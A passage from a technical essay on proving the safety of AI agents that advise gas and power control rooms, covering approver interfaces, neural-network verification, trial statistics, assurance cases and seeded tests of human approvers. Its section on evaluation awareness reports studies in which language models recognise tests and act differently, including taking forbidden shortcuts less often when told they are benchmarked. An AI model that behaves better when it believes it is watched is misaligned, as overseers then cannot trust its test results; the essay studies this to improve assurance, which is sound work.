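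The study gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, through one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
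| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from organising that information was smaller and uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval that included zero. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

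At the pressure station, such a prompt could show that this is the sixth reduction since midnight, that the pipes hold less gas than usual for the hour, and that frost is expected by seven. Like the approver's other readings, this information would have to come from a source other than the agent, which is why Hossain and colleagues built their prompt on a separate recorder. They also warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias.

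Even with the best of the four interfaces, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, more than twice the one-in-ten rate required for credit in the safety calculation. They also had good reason to be suspicious, since half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, but have not yet tested their design under those conditions.

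## Verifying the learned component

Because approvers may miss many of the agent's errors, an owner might seek safety credit for the agent itself by showing that it rarely makes dangerous recommendations. The evidence could be a mathematical proof about the neural network, a long run of tests without a failure, or a written argument that connects such evidence to a safety claim. All three work better for a small neural network with one fixed task than for an agent built on a language model.

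### Carrying bounds through a network

A neural network is a long formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Formal verification uses the formula to prove a statement about every input in a region, whereas testing checks only some of them.

Suppose a tiny, invented network chooses the pressure station's setpoint from two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, c, is how cold the forecast is, and the second, f, is the gas flow. The network has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

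h₁ = max(0, c + f)

h₂ = max(0, c + f − 1)

setpoint = 1.3 + 0.3h₁ − 0.2h₂ bar

The owner wants proof that the setpoint never exceeds 1.8 bar. The simplest method works through the formula, calculating the range of each step from the ranges of its inputs. Since c + f lies between 0 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Combining the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂ gives a maximum setpoint of 1.3 + 0.6 − 0 = 1.9 bar, which is above the limit, so this method can't prove that the limit holds. But that combination is impossible, because h₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then h₂ is 1 as well.

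A better method splits the inputs into two cases at c + f = 1, where the second neuron switches on, and uses the formula for each case instead of the ranges. When c + f is at most 1, h₂ is zero and the setpoint is 1.3 + 0.3(c + f), which is at most 1.6 bar. When c + f is at least 1, the setpoint is 1.5 + 0.1(c + f), which is at most 1.7 bar. The limit therefore holds for every input in the region.

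Each neuron that may be on or off doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could have about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools bound the network's output over many cases at once and split those cases into smaller groups only where the bounds are too loose.

### What current tools can handle

Research groups compare their tools at a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won both times. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

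The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems, each combining a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 138 million. The largest one classifies images, and its easiest problems change only one pixel. A set of 45 collision-avoidance networks, which advise aircraft how to turn, is closer to plant control. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. Some control networks were even smaller, with two to six inputs, and for these the tools had to prove safety over the whole range of states defined by the problem.

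Verification can be slow even for networks that researchers trained to be easier to verify. One image classifier was right on 83.5% of test images, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer stayed right under tiny changes to the image for only 66.0% of them. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts reached the 1,000-second time limit.

Verifiers also have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards ten for a right one, and some problems contain hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a network that comes extremely close to a limit could cross it in practice despite the proof. At the station, proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.79 bar, would probably solve this.

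### Proofs about power-grid networks

One set of competition problems, from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, concerns neural networks that predict the cheapest workable generator schedule from the loads around the grid. The networks have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. Verification tools must show that the predictions never break limits on power balance, line flow, generator output or voltage by more than a set tolerance. The loads vary only around a pattern for which a workable schedule exists, and according to the proposal, these variations do not exactly match physical laws. A proof would therefore not cover a very different load pattern, or the same grid with a line out of service.

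In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis had earlier studied neural networks that classify a grid's condition as safe or unsafe. On test grids with up to 162 nodes, they proved that the classification cannot change within certain ranges of operating conditions. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke and colleagues calculated the worst violation that a network's generator schedules could cause anywhere in its input region. This violation occurred at the edge of the region and could be about ten times as large as the worst one that conventional sampling had found. Random tests rarely land on the edges, so a proof is preferable when one is possible.

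The proof is correct, but it covers only inputs within the specified range. If a faulty meter sends the station's small network a flow of 3 instead of a value between 0 and 1, on a day when c is 1, the formula gives 1.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.9 bar. The proof also does not show that the meter is accurate, or that 1.7 bar is a sensible setpoint on a mild afternoon.

A fixed gate can enforce the 1.8 bar limit without any proof about the network. Proofs are more useful for properties that compare several possible inputs, because a gate checks only one input at a time. For example, an owner might want to know that a colder forecast never lowers the setpoint. The small network has this property because its setpoint rises with c in both cases. The competition's newest format for specifying properties can express such comparisons.

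Some tools can also analyze a network's decisions over time. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, can check whether a network that drives a car keeps a safe distance over a set period. For the station, this kind of analysis could reveal a harmful series of small reductions, but it would need an accurate model of the town's pipes.

### Why these proofs do not reach a language-model agent

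The competition comes closest to language in a problem set called safeNLP, whose networks decide, for instance, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The tools try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its known rewordings. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, so a new rewording could fall outside the box.

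Part of the difficulty is size, because large language models use a design called the transformer and have billions of parameters. One of the competition's problem sets uses small transformers that classify images, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another includes transformers in image-generating networks of at most 68 million parameters. But even a much faster verifier would need an input region and a property to check. An agent's input includes free text, documents and the results of its own tool calls, and nobody can define the region that contains all sensible reports about a gas network. The property "gives good advice" is no easier to define. The agent also acts in several steps, and the result of a tool call in one step changes the input to the next.

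An owner can avoid some of this by having a small network with proven limits calculate the setpoint and using the language model only to explain it and answer questions. The proof would then cover the setpoint but not the explanation, which could still lead the operator to override a good setpoint.

### Counting failure-free trials

Testing doesn't require access to the agent's internals. If the agent makes a dangerous recommendation with probability p, the chance of none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the owner needs enough trials that an agent with rate p would get through them all at most 5% of the time. Writing α for that 5%,

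(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/α) / p

Since ln(20) is about 3, the owner needs about 3/p trials. The station's engineers assumed that p was 1 in 10,000, which means about 30,000 trials without a dangerous recommendation. At 2,000 recommendations a year, those trials would take 15 years.

The agent's advice is part of normal operation, so the hourly limits for integrity levels are the appropriate comparison. The table uses the least strict rate in each band.

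| Claim | Most dangerous recommendations allowed a year | Failure-free trials needed | Years at the station's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, the station's assumption | 0.2 | 30,000 | 15 |
| SIL 1 (10⁻⁵ per hour) | 0.088 | 68,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 (10⁻⁶ per hour) | 0.0088 | 680,000 | 340 |
| SIL 3 (10⁻⁷ per hour) | 0.00088 | 6.8 million | 3,400 |

The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore too high even for SIL 1. An agent also needs a true rate well below the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail the 30,000-trial test about a quarter of the time. A single dangerous recommendation during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, provided the owner leaves the agent unchanged.

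Testing can support more modest claims. An agent that checks operators' setpoints would need to catch all of about 30 planted errors to support the claim that it misses fewer than one in ten. If the planted errors resemble real ones, that would match the most credit an ordinary control system can be given.

Butler and Finelli showed that testing life-critical software, such as flight controls, to very low failure rates would take impractically long. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on 1,000 machines. They also found that statistical models that extrapolate from the faults developers have found and fixed still require excessive testing.

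Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If every error rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that n failure-free trials will be followed by another n is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is just over one half. After ten clean years at the station, the odds of ten more would be roughly even. Most people would probably expect a better guarantee from a ten-year record.

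Prior evidence can improve those odds, but the owner has to justify it. Suppose earlier simulations and a design review make the engineers 80% confident that the agent's error rate is 1 in 100,000 and 20% confident that it is 1 in 1,000. Each failure-free trial is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so about 1,600 of them would raise the engineers' confidence in that rate to 95%. If the higher rate were 2 in 10,000 instead, they would need about 8,200 trials, because the two rates are harder to tell apart. Littlewood and Strigini warn that anyone who reaches an extreme claim after little testing must have started with a strong belief in it.

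### What the trials have to represent

Testing in a simulator avoids the 15-year wait. The language models in GridMind took between 25 and 93 seconds to rank line outages. At that speed, one copy of a language model could complete 30,000 trials in nine to 32 days. Every answer must still be checked, and for setpoints a model of the pipes can do this, but any error in that model would affect the whole test.

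Which trials the testers choose matters more than how many they run. In the earlier example, the agent made dangerous recommendations at a rate of 1 in 100,000 in ordinary conditions but 1 in 10,000 overall, because of rare conditions such as a severe frost. If the testers used only ordinary conditions, this agent would pass the 30,000-trial test about three times in four, even though its overall rate is ten times higher than its rate in the tested conditions.

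A representative test in which 1% of trials involve unusual conditions would include about 300 such trials, enough to show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below 1 in 100. The owner should therefore set a target for each important condition and test it separately. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in severe frost takes 3,000 frost trials, and the town may not provide that many even over decades.

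Trials also have to be independent. The agent makes about 38 recommendations a week, but those made during a week of frost would share the same weather, the same faulty meter and perhaps the same mistake. Statistically, they may count as closer to one trial than to 38. Trials made by copying one simulated frost and changing the numbers slightly have the same problem.

Even good trial results go out of date. If the utility connects a new housing estate or replaces a main, the same setpoint produces different pressures across town. The owner could keep the old trials for conditions that have not changed, but would have to show which conditions those are. After an update to the agent, any of the trials may no longer hold, so the owner would have to reconsider all of them.

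Many language models also give different answers to the same question, because they generate text partly at random. The formula still works if each trial uses a new situation and the settings the control room will use. The randomness matters more when engineers investigate a failure. If the agent gives a dangerous answer to a particular situation 5% of the time, a single repeat will look safe 19 times out of 20. After an attempted fix, the engineers would need 59 consecutive safe repeats to show with 95% confidence that the rate in that situation is now below 5%.

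Developers can also use the variation. Chehade and Zhu had their model propose several switching plans for each wildfire shutoff, discarded the invalid ones and kept the one that scored best. An owner who uses this method should test the whole procedure, since the error rate of a single answer is no longer the error rate of the plan the operator sees.

### Error rates measured on grid tasks

Published tests of AI on grid tasks are far too small to support the rates in the table. GridMind's perfect success rate in scheduling generators came from models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Jin and colleagues timed the task over five runs. If each model's success rate is based on those five runs, it is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

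Success also needs to be defined carefully. In an example session, GridMind reported a solved schedule with 3,868 megawatts of generation for 4,242 megawatts of load. Generation has to cover load and losses, so something was wrong, though possibly only in how the software added up the totals. The agent pointed out the discrepancy and suggested checks, as an operator would want, but the solver had still reported success.

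Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for the outage-ranking task. Five of the six models gave a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini gave 165% and a different list of critical lines. The five may well be right, but models often share errors, so a control room could not treat their agreement as proof.

Chehade and Zhu trained the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini and reported a single-digit failure rate, but they had only 200 scenarios to divide between training and testing. Even 200 tests without a failure could not have supported a claim that the rate was below 1.5%.

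In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on simulated grids to train a neural network that sets generator outputs directly. In one version, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the network's decisions during training. In another, a human expert also corrected doubtful scores. Neither the language model nor the expert took part after training ended.

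| Training method | Limits broken, 30-node grid | Limits broken, 118-node grid |
|---|---|---|
| Physical simulation only | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| With scores from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| With expert corrections too | 2.5% | 8.3% |

These figures are the average share of voltage, line-flow and generator limits that the network broke in each simulated hour. The larger grid has about 400 such limits, so even the best version broke more than 30 in an average hour. Tu and colleagues tested ten simulated days with one fixed random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences between versions, especially on the larger grid. The expert's corrections also made the smaller grid about 10% more expensive to run than it was with the language model's scores alone.

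None of these percentages is a rate of dangerous failures. A slightly low voltage in a simulation may harm nobody, and a failed power-flow calculation would stop a plan before it reached an operator. But the Greek control-room prototype chose the wrong tool or settings in 3.5% of ordinary runs. Even if only one error in 100 were dangerous, the station's agent would produce 0.7 dangerous recommendations a year at that error rate. If human approval were given no credit for reducing risk, the trip would need a PFD of about 1.4×10⁻⁴, close to the boundary of SIL 4.

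Most of the language models in these tests date from 2025, so newer models may well do better. But there appears to be no public test on grid or gas operations large enough to show a dangerous error rate below 1 in 10,000. Even if all 1,416 benchmark runs of the Greek prototype had been correct, they would only have shown an error rate below about 1 in 470.

### Assurance cases and the AMLAS method

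Neither proofs nor tests are likely to be enough on their own, so safety engineers often combine them in an assurance case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim is supported by smaller claims, each backed by evidence. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build such an argument for a learned component. It was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

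*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to components that learn by trial and reward, as the agents at the Fadhili gas plant do. The table applies the paper's six stages to the pressure station, with invented examples.

| Stage | What the team produces | Example at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, and a description of its surroundings | Advice must not cause excess pressure or cut off supply |
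| Requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can build and test | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 setpoints that a pipe model judges dangerous |
| Data management | Plans for training, internal testing and independent verification | A simulator that includes frosts and faulty meters |
| Learning | The trained model, a development log and internal test results | A record of every reward the team tried |
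| Verification | Results from the verification plan, and a log | 30,000 new scenarios from a separate team |
| Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | Trials with the real gate, screen and operators |

The extension changes the middle stages most. With supervised learning, a team can often judge each answer, such as whether an image shows a tumour, separately. When an agent learns by trial and reward, each action changes the situation it faces next, so Imrie and colleagues recommend judging whole sequences of actions. They also replace fixed datasets with a training plan, because the simulator generates the data as the agent learns. The simulator must reproduce real behaviour accurately and cover the conditions in which the agent will work.

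Engineers should also identify safety requirements that conflict with the agent's goal. At the station, lower pressure reduces leakage, so an agent rewarded only for saving gas would learn to undersupply the town. The team could penalise low pressure in the same reward or track it separately with its own limit.

Imrie and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Their collision requirement gives a probability of 0.1 but is ambiguously worded, and presumably allows a collision on one mission in ten. These targets suit a demonstration but are far weaker than anything a gas network could accept. The requirements stage should also catch ambiguous wording like this, since a tester who misread the requirement would test for the wrong thing.

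An assurance case makes assumptions easier to challenge. Suppose the station's owner claims that the agent is safe in severe frost because it passed 3,000 simulated frost trials. The owner must then also state that the simulator predicts frost pressures correctly, and give evidence for it. A reviewer may discover that the utility last recorded a severe frost before it installed its present meters. A table of test results would probably not have revealed this gap.

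However, the case can't make up for missing evidence when 30,000 trials are needed and only 3,000 have been run. AMLAS also assumes that the system-level safety requirements are correct, so the wider safety case has to justify them. If nobody listed low pressure as a hazard, a team could complete every stage and still produce an agent that leaves the town without heating.

People who write an assurance case may also look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet's safety case had recently been completed, but the official review in 2009 found that the work had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe. An owner who has already bought an agent is under similar pressure, so someone outside the project should have the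 job of trying to refute the argument.

For an agent that uses a commercial language model, the owner can't complete the data management and learning stages properly, because the supplier controls the training and seldom discloses the data. The case then has to rely mainly on tests of the complete agent in its final configuration. If the agent passed 3,000 representative trials, the owner could claim a dangerous error rate below 1 in 1,000. At the station's rate of recommendations, that would still allow up to two dangerous ones a year, ten times as many as the engineers assumed.

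## Proof testing the agent and its approvers

An agent that passed 3,000 trials before installation can go wrong later without anyone noticing, just as the station's trip can, and so can the people who approve its recommendations. The owner has to keep testing both, but proof testing was designed for valves and needs some changes for software and more for people.

### What a proof test misses

To test the station's trip, a technician might apply a high pressure to the sensor and check that the valve closes. The earlier formula, PFD ≈ λτ/2, assumes that this test reveals every hidden failure. But a valve can travel all the way and still leak, or close easily in a test and stick against a full flow of gas. Valve Magazine (2017) puts the effectiveness of a test that only confirms full travel at about 70%, and says it may be much lower if the valve has to shut tightly.

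Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, therefore split the failure rate into failures that the test reveals and failures that stay hidden until a demand arrives or an overhaul renews the equipment. If C is the test's coverage, meaning the share of dangerous hidden failures it reveals, and T is the service life, then

PFD ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

The second term treats the missed failures as if they were tested only at the end of the service life. exida's *Why proof test coverage is so important for a SIF* calls the service life the mission time and defines it as the time the function must work without a major overhaul or replacement.

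With λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests, 90% coverage and a service life of 15 years (131,400 hours), the PFD is about 0.021. The failures that the tests detect contribute 0.0079, and the 10% that they miss contribute more, 0.0131. With perfect tests the PFD was about 0.009, so the trip drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

Testing more often barely helps, because the second term alone would keep the trip in SIL 1 even with daily tests. The owner could instead replace the equipment every two years, which would lower the PFD to 0.0096, or find a test that reveals more failures.

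A system with low proof test coverage can still have few hidden failures. Goble's *How to calculate proof test coverage* compares two versions of a product with the same total rate of dangerous failures. In the version with better automatic diagnostics, the proof test reveals only 20% of the failures the diagnostics miss, because the diagnostics have already caught most of what the test could find. Yet only 8 failures per billion hours stay hidden in that version, compared with 18 in the other. An agent should likewise be judged by how many failures remain hidden after both monitoring and testing.

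### Hidden failures of an agent

An agent has a hidden failure when something has made it more likely to recommend something dangerous, but its setpoints still look sensible on ordinary days. The following are some examples for the pressure station.

| What has changed | Example | Test that would reveal it | When to test, besides the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant data have drifted away from the training data | A new housing estate changes the evening flow | New trials built from recent data, and a comparison of forecast and measured flow | Forecast errors leave their usual range, or a large customer joins or leaves |
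| The vendor has updated the model | A familiar situation now produces 1.7 bar instead of 1.5 | Stored situations, with answers compared against those of the accepted version | A new version number, a vendor's notice, or a shift in a small daily sample |
| Someone has altered the instructions or tools | A flow tool starts to return different units | A file comparison, then a full trial of each tool with a known answer | Any edit, new tool or change of permissions |
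| The network model is out of date | The model includes a main that the utility has closed | Predicted pressures compared with readings from separate loggers | A completed work order or a changed valve position |

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that changes to a production process can degrade a model, and they want vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice. But a vendor can disclose only what it has noticed, and it may not think a routine model update is worth reporting. An owner can ask for a fixed version in the contract and also run a few stored situations through the agent every day to check that the version has not changed.

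A yearly schedule is a poor way to decide when to test for most of these failures. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous recommendations from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or two a year. If the update arrives halfway between yearly tests, the agent will make about one dangerous recommendation before the next test.

The test also has to be large enough. At the new rate, a test of 300 new situations has a 26% chance of including a dangerous answer, and a test of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Comparing setpoints with those of the accepted version needs far fewer situations, because the owner does not have to wait for a dangerous answer. If the update moves the setpoint by more than 0.1 bar in 5% of situations, a test of 59 stored situations has a 95% chance of including at least one such change. The owner would first need to know how much the accepted version's answers vary from run to run,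 and an engineer would have to decide whether each difference is a fault or an improvement.

Nobody can calculate C for an agent the way Goble does for hardware, because a neural network has no parts list with a failure rate for each part. A rough substitute is to plant faults in a copy of the agent, such as an old network model or a missing instruction, and count how many the test finds. Finding eight out of ten is still compatible with a coverage of 49%, and the count doesn't measure how well the test finds kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

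### Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

The factor λτ/2 comes from assuming that the chance of failure climbs steadily after each test. Software does not wear out, so an unchanged agent in an unchanged plant does not become more likely to be faulty over time. Its risk jumps when somebody changes the agent or the plant. Replacing a valve with one of the same type restores the trip to its earlier condition, but repairing an agent with a new instruction produces a different agent, which may need a new safety assessment.

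Passing a proof test is weaker evidence of future performance for an agent than for a valve. A valve that closes today will very probably close tomorrow at a similar pressure, but an agent that handles one frost correctly may mishandle the next because the wind or the wording of a maintenance note is different.

Reusing the same test set makes this worse. A developer who adjusts the agent's instructions until it passes 500 stored situations has fitted the agent to those situations, even without meaning to cheat. If the vendor receives the test data, the data may also end up in the next model's training set. The owner can keep using the stored set to spot changes, but should base any claim about error rates on new situations that neither the vendor nor the agent's developers have seen.

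### Models that recognise a test

A valve responds to pressure the same way whether the pressure comes from a technician or a real fault. A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because models can often distinguish the two, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, provided it answers honestly.

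Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers compared six models' behavior on a safety test about heeding warnings with their behavior in roughly similar real coding work. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

All six models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in real use, although the usual worry is that models will do better in tests. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they guessed correctly, and in 22.8% when they thought it was testing their resistance to malicious instructions. A control room's test could therefore make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better.

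Anthropic's latest figures suggest that its models are increasingly treating audits as tests and making choices influenced by this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model reviewed evidence of the model's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema reasonably objects that the report doesn't show whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

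In an informal experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's share hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Changing supplier would probably not avoid the problem, since Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being evaluated.

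Checking the agent's written reasoning for mentions of a test is not enough. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts gave no sign of this distinction. They also describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

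However, an agent that recognises a test does not always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. None of these studies involved gas pressures. An agent that recommends setpoints has a less obvious reason to behave differently in a test than one being audited for misconduct, so I would guess that the effect is smaller.

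To measure how often the test setting changes the agent's answers, engineers could replay recorded days as tests and compare the answers with the agent's original recommendations. If 59 randomly chosen pairs show no difference beyond the usual variation, the owner can claim with 95% confidence that the test setting changes the answer in fewer than 5% of such situations. The replay should use the real tools and data formats, because OpenAI found that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

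### Fake threats in airport baggage

Approvers also need to be tested during normal work, because in training they know an error is coming. The owner can insert known-bad recommendations among the real ones and record which of the bad ones the approvers accept. Airports have done something similar for decades with threat image projection. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea in *One year later* to proposals for radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

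The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, a message reveals that the threat was fictional, and the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image. If the screener misses the threat, another message reports the miss.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more of these real items. An increase of one standard deviation in the projection score raised the odds of passing a covert test by a little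 under half.

However, the scores overstated how well screeners detected threats. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they caught of the projected threats. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the projected images at one airport looked unrealistic. Detection of projected threats rose over the four years, but the data cannot show whether screeners improved or came to know the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. The study also did not compare screeners with and without projection, so it doesn't show how much projection improves detection.

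*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that easy images make it hard to tell good screeners from poor ones, because nearly everyone scores well. It also found that some screeners raised the alarm on up to 19% of bags with no projected threat, while others never did. A control room therefore has to record wrong refusals as well as missed errors, or an operator who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

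### How many seeded recommendations are enough

The earlier rule for failure-free trials also gives the number of seeded errors, n, that approvers must catch to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10%:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4

That means 29 seeded errors, all caught. If the owner allows one miss, the probability of exactly one miss has to be included:

0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

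The smallest n that satisfies this is 46, for which the left side is 0.048. With two misses, the owner needs 61.

Good approvers can easily fail the shorter test. A crew that misses 2% of errors would catch all 29 only 56% of the time, but would miss at most one of 46 about 77% of the time. The owner has to choose the test size in advance, because starting with 29 and adding more after every miss gives a poor crew several chances to pass, and the test no longer provides 95% confidence.

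At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the station would see about 60 seeded recommendations a year among its 2,000 real ones. The whole crew could complete a 46-item test in about nine months, but a single operator in a crew of five would need almost four years. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projected threats per screener to distinguish individuals even moderately well, and more once average scores passed 90%. The station can't realistically collect that many results per operator in live work, so it has to pool results across staff and assess individuals in a simulator.

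Pooling operators' results can hide a weak approver. If four operators each miss 2% of errors and the fifth misses 40%, the crew's average miss rate is 9.6%, which meets the target. That average is right for the trip calculation only if dangerous recommendations reach all five equally often. If the fifth operator receives more of them, for example by working most of the winter nights, the real miss rate will be higher.

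### Seeding without causing an accident

Approvers will accept some of the seeded errors, so the system has to stop those setpoints from reaching the valve. If approvers accept 10% of 60 seeded errors a year, the system has to withdraw six. Suppose the owner relies on a software flag in the ordinary control system to do this. Safety studies usually credit such a flag with a tenfold reduction in risk, which means assuming it fails one time in ten. If the seeded setpoints were high enough to cause excess pressure, the study would have to include 0.6 extra demands on the trip a year, three times as many as the agent would cause with no approver.

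Seeding only setpoints between 1.2 and 1.8 bar is safer. The gate blocks anything higher before an operator sees it, and 1.8 bar is well below the trip's limit of 2.4 bar. Setpoints near 1.2 bar still need care on a freezing morning. The control system should also require, for every setpoint, a release code that the seeding software cannot issue. A fault in the code system would then block a real recommendation instead of releasing a false one.

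As soon as the operator answers, the screen should reveal that the item was seeded and show the real recommendation for a separate decision, just as screeners inspect the bag again. During any delay, the operator might phone a technician or adjust a neighbouring station in response to a problem that doesn't exist. The owner should also suspend seeding during alarms and supply emergencies. This leaves approval untested when it matters most, so a simulator has to cover those conditions.

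Seeding may also damage trust, because operators who discover it by accident may reasonably feel tricked and start to dismiss real warnings as drills. The airport's screeners knew about the monitoring, and control-room staff should also know that seeded items exist, though not when they will appear. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In a control room, that would encourage operators to refuse anything unusual or to warn each other about current test items, so the results are probably better used to improve screens and training.

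Feedback can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projected threat. An operator who rejects a recommendation and learns that it was not a test should investigate, because the recommendation may be one of the agent's rare real errors.

Seeding 60 items a year also raises the share of bad recommendations from one in 10,000 to about one in 34. People catch rare errors less reliably, so the measured miss rate applies only while seeding continues. An owner who runs a test for nine months, claims the credit and then stops will be relying on a miss rate that is probably too low. Permanent seeding avoids this and may keep operators alert, but it adds about 60 decisions a year.

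The seeded items must also resemble the agent's real errors, in wording as well as numbers. Engineers could produce them by giving a copy of the agent a false flow reading and using its recommendation and explanation. But the operator's screen would still show the correct flow and expose the error, whereas a real faulty meter would show the operator the same false reading it gave the agent. Reproducing that fault in live work would mean falsifying the operator's instruments, which no owner should do.

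Seeded tests therefore have incomplete coverage, much like the valve test. Suppose approvers miss 10% of the dangerous recommendations that the tests represent, which make up 80% of the total, and all of the remaining 20%, which come from false readings. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 28%. With controller failures included, the trip would then need a PFD of 6.4×10⁻⁴ instead of the 8.3×10⁻⁴ calculated from the seeded results alone.

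## What the safety standards allow for AI

An owner with years of test results for the agent and its approvers must still persuade an assessor to accept those results, and assessors work from standards. The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, contains almost nothing on learned software. A technical report from 2024 classifies AI by the job it does and by how well engineers can check it, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 would adopt part of that classification.

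### How IEC 61508 grades software

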